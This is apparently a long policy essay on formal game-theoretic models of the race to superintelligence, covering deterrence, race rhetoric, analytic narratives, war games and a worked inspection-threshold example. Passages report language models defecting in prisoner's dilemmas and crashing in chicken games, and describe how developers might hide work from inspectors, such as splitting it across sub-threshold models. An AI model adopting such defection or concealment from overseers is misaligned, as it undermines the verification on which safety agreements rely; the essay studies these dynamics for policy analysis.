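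Tan and Hendrycks et al. agree that superintelligence could give one state a decisive advantage, but Tan calls deterrence a delusion, while Hendrycks and colleagues want to base policy on it. They disagree partly because the players in Tan's model can only deploy or wait, so they cannot sabotage a rival before it finishes building superintelligence. An official who read only one of the arguments would probably not notice how much its conclusion depends on which actions are available to the players.

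The commentary ends by calling for "a fundamental restructuring of the game itself" but barely mentions the paper's remedies. One is to make a developer post a large deposit, which it would lose if it deployed a system without independent safety certification. To align the developer's incentives with society's, the deposit would have to be twice each player's loss from a catastrophe. Tan admits nobody could pay that when the catastrophe is global ruin, though a smaller deposit would still help. The other remedy is to share the prize. With the numbers above, the loser would have to receive about 49 per cent of it, a far more specific and controversial demand than restructuring the game. Tan wrote both pieces, so the conditions and remedies were dropped in condensing a long paper into a short article, not through a journalist's distortion.

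### Race models and race talk

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in 2018 that talk of an AI race could be dangerous even if nobody was yet racing, because it encourages people to cut corners on safety and treat other countries as enemies. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that the evidence for a Chinese race to superintelligence was weak, and that American claims about one could help bring it about. Lalwani and Winter-Levy similarly advise governments, in *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence*, not to describe AI as a "wonder weapon" or stress the need to race.

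Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross (2004) found that a game's name can change how people play it. About two thirds of players cooperated at first in a prisoner's dilemma called the Community Game, but only about a third did when the same game was called the Wall Street Game. Formal modellers may have a similar effect when they put "race" or "prisoner's dilemma" in a title. RAND's *The Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), a newsletter for policy readers, introduced its subject with the story of the two prisoners, although the prisoner's dilemma was only one of two possible results in that year's RAND report.

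Modellers can reply that talk of an AI race predates their models. In 1983 Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck's book *The Fifth Generation* urged Americans to respond to Japan's challenge in AI, thirty years before Armstrong and colleagues published their race model. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces American chip policy partly to people who worry about AI safety, including Nick Bostrom, one of Armstrong's co-authors. But it describes Bostrom's papers only as an indirect source of some of the ideas, and those papers are about openness in AI development. Unlike a slogan about winning, models also show ways out of a race, such as Tan's deposits and Gan's inspections.

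The reply is convincing about where the race talk came from, but a model can still make that talk seem more authoritative. Tan's paper cites *Situational Awareness*, a widely read 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, as evidence that people see safety testing as too great a burden for the United States. The model then assumes that a race is already under way, and the commentary, written for officials, describes states as compelled to race. An opinion from an informal essay can then look like a mathematical result. Nobody has shown that this sequence has changed a government's decision, and race talk from company leaders and presidents probably matters far more.

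### What a policy reader should ask for

An official who receives advice based on a model should ask for a plain list of what each term means in practice. If the advice is to deter a "breakout", for example, the list should include which activity counts as one, how inspectors would recognise it, and what a country would gain from it.

The official also needs to know where every important number came from. Gan's papers have a good format for this, a table that separates assumptions, targets taken from another scenario, and values fitted to match those targets. Measured quantities would need their own label, so that a reader could see if there were none. Next to each number, the adviser should give the value at which the recommendation would change. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, no pause is possible if monitoring costs more than about 1.7 times the assumed amount, and that threshold is more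 useful to a negotiator than the date of month 18.9.

Advisers should name the players and actions they left out, add the one most likely to reverse the advice, and run the model again. They should also compare the proposed policy with at least one serious alternative and with doing nothing, including the costs of each. If they can't estimate the costs, they can still say which policy reduces the danger more, but they should not claim it is the better choice.

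Finally, a reader should know who did the work and who had an interest in the result. Gan discloses using Claude to derive and check the algebra, write the code and edit both papers. Claude is made by Anthropic, which signed the accord that one of the papers evaluates. Gan checked the output and takes responsibility for it, and nothing suggests that the software favoured its maker. But a government planning to rely on the results should have someone else reproduce them, preferably without Claude.

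## Combining formal models with interviews, cases and war games

A modeller needs evidence from outside the mathematics to say what a rival wants, what it believes and which moves it might think of. Researchers can get this evidence in several ways, from reading archives to running war games in which people play the rivals.

### A game built for one case

In 1998 Robert Bates, Avner Greif, Margaret Levi, Jean-Laurent Rosenthal and Barry Weingast published *Analytic Narratives*, a book of five historical studies. Each study combines the story of one episode with an analysis of the choices people faced in it. Levi and Weingast explain the method in *Analytic Narratives and Case Studies*. The researcher first uses the historical record to establish who the main players were, what they wanted and what each could do at each point. The researcher then builds a model, usually a game with a definite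 order of moves, and uses it to predict how events would have gone if some condition had been different. Other evidence may confirm or contradict those predictions. The method makes it harder to pick players and payoffs for convenience, because they have to match a particular time and place.

Mongin's (2018) handbook chapter *Analytic Narratives* summarises Greif's study of medieval Genoa. The city's clans lived in peace under elected consuls until 1164 and then fought for thirty years. From 1194 an appointed outsider, the podestà, governed the city, and peace returned, although the balance between the clans seems to have changed little.

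In Greif's game, one clan decides whether to challenge another for control of the city, the second decides whether to fight, and the podestà decides whom to help. If the second clan fights, the podestà joins it. If it gives in, he makes a deal with the challenger. The second clan would therefore fight, and the first, expecting to face both that clan and the podestà, doesn't challenge it. This works only if the podestà's pay and soldiers give him the motive and the means to behave this way, so a historian using the model knows to look up those details.

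Mongin doubts that moves called "to challenge" and "to fight" correspond to real actions by the clans. The podestà moves last in the model because that suits the theory, not because he acted last in history. The moves "race" and "pause" in AI models have the same weakness. A company races through many separate actions, such as signing contracts for chips, hiring people and cutting a test short, rather than through a single decision to race.

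In his review "Rational Choice History: A Case of Excessive Ambition", Elster (2000) objected that the book largely assumed the motives in its models instead of showing that people had them. Even if a motive would explain an action, the person may have had a different one.

In *Analytic Narratives*, a game only narrows the possible explanations, and the researcher must then look for evidence outside it. The book gives an example that Levi and Weingast repeat. A country keeps a large, expensive army, and its opponent does not attack. The army may be keeping the peace, or the opponent may never have wanted to attack and the army is a waste of money. Both explanations fit the same facts, and only evidence about the opponent's beliefs can separate them. Similarly, if two AI developers kept to a pause under strict inspection, it would be unclear whether the inspection had deterred them or neither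 had wanted to break the pause. Looking for outside evidence answers Elster's objection in principle, but a reader still has to check whether a particular study found it.

Levi and Weingast call the difficulty of generalising from one case the "Achilles' heel" of analytic narratives. *Analytic Narratives Revisited*, a reply to critics, says that unique events are too important to leave aside. This is also a good reason to study the AI race, which has no earlier instance.

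Another critic, Daniel Carpenter, pointed out that causes often occur together, as when a war coincides with a depression. Levi and Weingast think a model can help by predicting what would have happened if only one had occurred. When OpenAI paused part of its training in August 2026, for example, it had just had a serious incident and could also expect investigations. A model could predict the effect of either one alone, but nobody could have observed that effect.

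### What the decision-makers believed

A model can predict the right action for the wrong reason. Process tracing tests for this by following a decision step by step through documents, interviews and other records. The researcher uses this evidence to judge whether each player really knew, feared and considered what the model assumes.

Levi and Weingast call game theory "largely irrelevant" to process tracing, because they think process tracing concentrates on variables instead of on actors and their strategies. But Peter Lorentzen, Taylor Fravel and Jack Paine (2017), in *Qualitative Investigation of Theoretical Models*, argued that researchers can use process tracing to evaluate a formal model, including its assumptions and proposed mechanism. Hein Goemans and William Spaniel (2016), in *Multimethod Research*, also argued for pairing formal theory with case studies. Both papers seem to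 be right, because a game specifies who should have feared what, and a researcher with access to minutes and letters can look for evidence of that fear.

Two battles of the Second World War show how much such evidence can matter. Haywood, a colonel in the US Air Force, modelled both in the early 1950s. In the first, a Japanese convoy could sail north or south of the island of New Britain, and an American general had to choose where to concentrate his search. In Haywood's figures, searching the misty northern route allowed two days of bombing whichever way the convoy went. Searching the south allowed three days if the convoy was there and one if it wasn't. The Japanese commander could limit the bombing to two days by going north, and the American could guarantee two days by searching there. Both chose north, as they would in equilibrium.

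The second battle, near Avranches in Normandy, also seemed suitable for a game, but Haywood's model wrongly assumed that the American and German generals each chose a plan without knowing the other's. Mongin notes that, as was later discovered, the Allies had broken the German code and the American general knew his opponent's orders. Haywood could not have found the mistake by checking his algebra, because it was in his assumption about what the generals knew.

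A researcher could study OpenAI's August pause in the same way. Suppose she gives a 50 per cent chance to each of two explanations: the company was fixing its own fault, or it hoped its rivals would follow. She thinks there is an 80 per cent chance of finding an internal memo about the rivals' likely response if the company hoped they would follow, and a 20 per cent chance if it was fixing a fault. Finding the memo would then raise the probability that it hoped they would follow from 50 to 80 per cent. But a company that likes to look public-spirited may choose which documents to release. If the memo would turn up 60 per cent of the time even when the company was fixing a fault, finding it would raise that probability only to 57 per cent.

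Executives may not be candid in interviews, because they know that rivals and regulators may read what they say. An interviewer can reduce this problem by questioning several people from the same company separately, asking them to rank the possible outcomes before anyone mentions a game, and comparing their answers with records made before the decision. Interviewees may also mention an option that the modeller missed, but only if they have already thought of it.

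### Letting players invent their own moves

Participants in a war game receive a scenario, a role and some rules, and they produce moves and arguments that nobody had put in a payoff table. In *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025) report on 43 sessions of "Intelligence Rising", a game about the race to advanced AI, held between September 2020 and July 2024. The sessions lasted almost 200 hours in total.

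Players form four teams representing two governments and two technology companies. Each turn covers about two years. In it, each team chooses up to two policy actions of any kind and divides its research effort among projects. Teams commit to these choices before learning what the others have done, and they can keep some of their choices secret. A facilitator then decides what happens, sometimes by rolling dice.

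Players' moves included bribing a rival's researchers, pooling cyber forces with an ally, blockading Taiwan's chip exports, and signing a research treaty while secretly breaking it. Few modellers would have thought of all these moves.

In quite a few games, the side that was behind near the end attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. The sides agreed to slow down or develop the technology jointly in only a few games, and they often broke these agreements. No team delayed deploying the most advanced AI because of an imminent safety concern, although the facilitator explicitly offered this choice in almost all games and many players knew about the risks.

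The format makes this last pattern more likely. The teams have victory conditions, a bad dice roll hurts nobody, and players who can see the end coming have no later rounds to protect, as in the last round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Defections can also be common even when each team is likely to comply. The facilitator may ask each team in private whether it will comply with a treaty. If each of four teams independently had an 80 per cent chance of complying, 59 per cent of treaties would still have at least one defector.

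Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge the limits of their evidence. Three facilitators helped design the game, ran it, ruled on the players' moves and then wrote the paper with a fourth author, largely from memory. They had record forms for only 17 of the 43 games. They had discussed their impressions with each other over the years, so those impressions are not independent. Their rulings also varied on matters such as how safe an advanced system turned out to be.

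Some of the findings also come from the game's design. The designers made companies race ahead unless governments acted early, so unsurprisingly, companies usually outpaced governments. The players were mainly Americans and Europeans, and those playing the Chinese government tended to give safety a high priority. Their choices are evidence of how Western players imagine the Chinese government, not of its actual priorities.

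The sessions also can't show the effect of changing one condition, because nobody repeated them with everything else held fixed. Suppose strict inspection lowers the share of treaties with a defector from 60 to 30 per cent. An analyst would need about 84 games, half of them with strict inspection, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that effect at the usual significance level. That is nearly twice as many games as the three facilitators ran in four years, and every game would have to produce a treaty.

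Role-players predicted real conflicts rather well in Green's experiments, but he could compare their decisions with what had happened. No such check is possible for a war game about technology that does not exist yet, so the game is more useful for finding moves that the formal model omits than for estimating how often people would make them.

### Language models in the players' seats

A researcher who can't assemble 84 groups of people can give the roles to language models and run the game thousands of times. The models receive a written scenario and produce a large set of choices under conditions that the researcher controls.

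*GT-HarmBench* tested 15 models on 1,535 scenarios, with each model playing against a copy of itself. Overall, the models made the choice that was best for both players together 61 per cent of the time. The figure was 77 per cent in chicken, 57 per cent in the stag hunt and 47 per cent in the prisoner's dilemma.

The models differed widely around these averages. In the prisoner's dilemma, Claude 4.5 Opus cooperated 98 per cent of the time and Grok 4.1 Fast 2 per cent, so an experimenter could get almost any result by choosing the model. Presentation also affected the results. Adding numerical payoffs to the stories lowered the share of jointly best choices by about 11 percentage points. When the researchers removed the story from the prisoner's dilemma and left only the payoffs, the models chose the equilibrium action 91 per cent of the time, perhaps because they recognised a textbook problem.

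The Wall Street Game experiment showed that people are also sensitive to wording, but they may not respond to the same words as language models. *GT-HarmBench* had no human players, so it doesn't compare the two.

Running a model many times also gives less information than it seems to. When the researchers repeated part of the test, the models gave their majority answer in 92 per cent of the runs, so a thousand runs of one model are closer to one person's repeated answers than to a survey of a thousand people.

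*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) directly compared human players with language models. In the study, 214 national security experts worked in teams to play a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and language models then simulated the teams. The responses agreed broadly but differed significantly in particular actions, and the models could be more aggressive. Telling a model that its players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to its responses. Simulated discussions within a team were oddly harmonious, which is a serious flaw if the analyst wants to know how a divided government would decide. The models in that study are now several generations old, and newer ones may imitate people better, but showing this would require testing them against people again.

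Language models can still help generate ideas. In *GT-HarmBench*'s games of chicken, binding contracts raised joint crashes from 6 to 38 per cent. Models that were told the other side would swerve often drove straight on. An analyst could test the same contract on human players. The results are also direct evidence about the models themselves, which matters if companies or armies let them make such decisions.

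### One model, thousands of assumptions

Exploratory modelling helps when many of a model's numbers are guesses. In *Exploratory Modeling for Policy Analysis*, Steven Bankes (1993) distinguished models that combine known facts to represent a real system from models that explore what various guesses would imply. If nobody knows the probability of catastrophe, the analyst can run the model with thousands of values and record which values lead to which results.

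Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) applied this idea to policy in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*. In their approach, called robust decision-making, an analyst looks for a policy that does acceptably well across a wide range of futures, even if another policy would do better in the most likely one. The analyst then searches for the conditions under which the chosen policy fails.

In the race-or-pause game, the results of such a sweep depend heavily on the range of payoffs assumed. Suppose p is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 50 per cent, and losing to a rival is as bad as winning is good. If ruin is between 1 and 100 times as bad as winning is good, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, about 30 per cent of cases are prisoner's dilemmas and the rest are stag hunts. If the ratio instead runs from 0.1 to 10, spread in the same way, about 76 per cent are prisoner's dilemmas. These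 figures were calculated for this example and don't come from a study.

Only the ranges changed between the two runs, so neither percentage is an estimate of how likely a prisoner's dilemma is. But the boundary between the games is p = W/(W + |D|) in both runs, and readers can use it to see which game their own estimates imply. The sweep also draws p and the ratio independently, although a more powerful AI might raise both the danger and the value of winning. Trying more values also won't reveal a player or a move that the model left out.

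### Should two developers agree to stop at a threshold?

An analyst can use these methods together on one question. Suppose firms A and B are considering an agreement to stop as soon as either has a model that can do most of the research for its successor without supervision. The interview answers, war-game results and numbers below are invented to show the procedure.

Before choosing a game, the analyst interviews the people who control each firm's largest training runs. She asks what chance of ruining everyone they would accept in order to win, if their rival had verifiably stopped. Firm A's leaders say 10 per cent and firm B's say 25. These answers imply that A's leaders consider ruin 9 times as bad as winning is good, while B's consider it 3 times as bad. Both put the danger of passing the threshold at 5 per cent. She also asks who could overrule the decision, what test would show that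 a model had crossed the threshold, and how a firm might hide its work from inspectors. Engineers will probably know more about the last two than the chief executive does.

She then builds a game in which each firm, after signing, either stops or secretly continues. Inspectors catch a cheater in time with probability d, in which case the agreement collapses and both firms race. Otherwise the cheater races alone. Winning is worth 1, losing is worth −1, ruin is worth −r and stopping together is worth 0. Cheating is worth (1 − d)(1 − p) − rp, so a firm stops if d is at least 1 − rp/(1 − p).

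Next she varies the numbers. The table shows how often inspectors have to catch a cheater.

| Chance of catastrophe | r = 3 | r = 9 | r = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 94% | 82% | 39% |
| 5% | 84% | 53% | Not needed |
| 10% | 67% | Not needed | Not needed |
| 20% | 25% | Not needed | Not needed |

At a danger of 5 per cent, a detection rate of 53 per cent would deter A, but deterring B would take 84 per cent, so the inspections have to be good enough to deter whichever firm is less worried. "Not needed" means only that a firm wouldn't benefit from cheating if the other has stopped. Each firm might still want inspectors to reassure it that the other has stopped.

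Suppose the firms can have weak inspections that catch half of all cheating and cost nothing, or strong ones that catch 85 per cent and cost each firm 0.1. Across the twelve cases in the table, with both firms alike, strong inspections leave a firm at most 0.1 worse off than weak ones. Weak inspections can leave it 0.35 worse off than strong ones, because an agreement that strong inspections would have saved collapses into a race. Strong inspections are therefore the more robust choice, unless the analyst can rule out the cases in which weak ones fail.

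The war game comes next, once there is a specific agreement for the teams to attack. The analyst recruits a facilitator who did not help build the model, and she writes the main rules for deciding results before the game starts. She gives several groups the same briefing, adds teams for investors, the government and other developers, and doesn't tell anyone which turn is the last. Before each turn, every team writes down what it expects the others to do, because its moves alone would not reveal this. Before the game, she can also have language models suggest hundreds of ways round the threshold and ask engineers to discard those that wouldn't work.

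Suppose the players find that Firm A splits its work between two models, each just below the threshold, and that a third developer, C, which never signed, crosses the threshold while the others are waiting. The first problem calls for redrafting the threshold to cover models working together, while the second requires a change to the game.

In the revised game, there is a 10 per cent chance that C builds the first system during the stop, and C's system is as dangerous as anyone else's. If either A or B kept building, it would finish before C. This makes stopping less attractive, so the detection rate needed to deter cheating rises from 53 to 67 per cent for A and from 84 to 96 per cent for B. B would rather race from the start than sign if C's chance were above 14 per cent, while A would still sign at anything up to 32 per cent.

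An exit clause that let A and B resume when C came close would help. If they noticed in time to overtake C in 80 per cent of cases, the detection rate needed for B would fall to 88 per cent, which is still more than the strong inspections can achieve. The analyst's advice therefore changes from paying for strong inspections to getting C to sign first or improving the inspections further. She also has new questions to take back to the interviewees, such as how far behind C is and how they would know.

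The analyst should decide before she starts what would make her drop the model. If engineers can't agree on a test for the threshold, "stop" has no definite meaning and the payoffs attached to it are useless. The model would also be of little use if the leaders' answers varied so much that the required detection rate could be anything from 0 to 94 per cent, and no affordable study would narrow the range. If new groups of players keep deciding the outcome with moves that the model leaves out, even after two or three revisions, she should stop adding to it. She could then give the firms the list of moves and the interview findings, without a detection rate.
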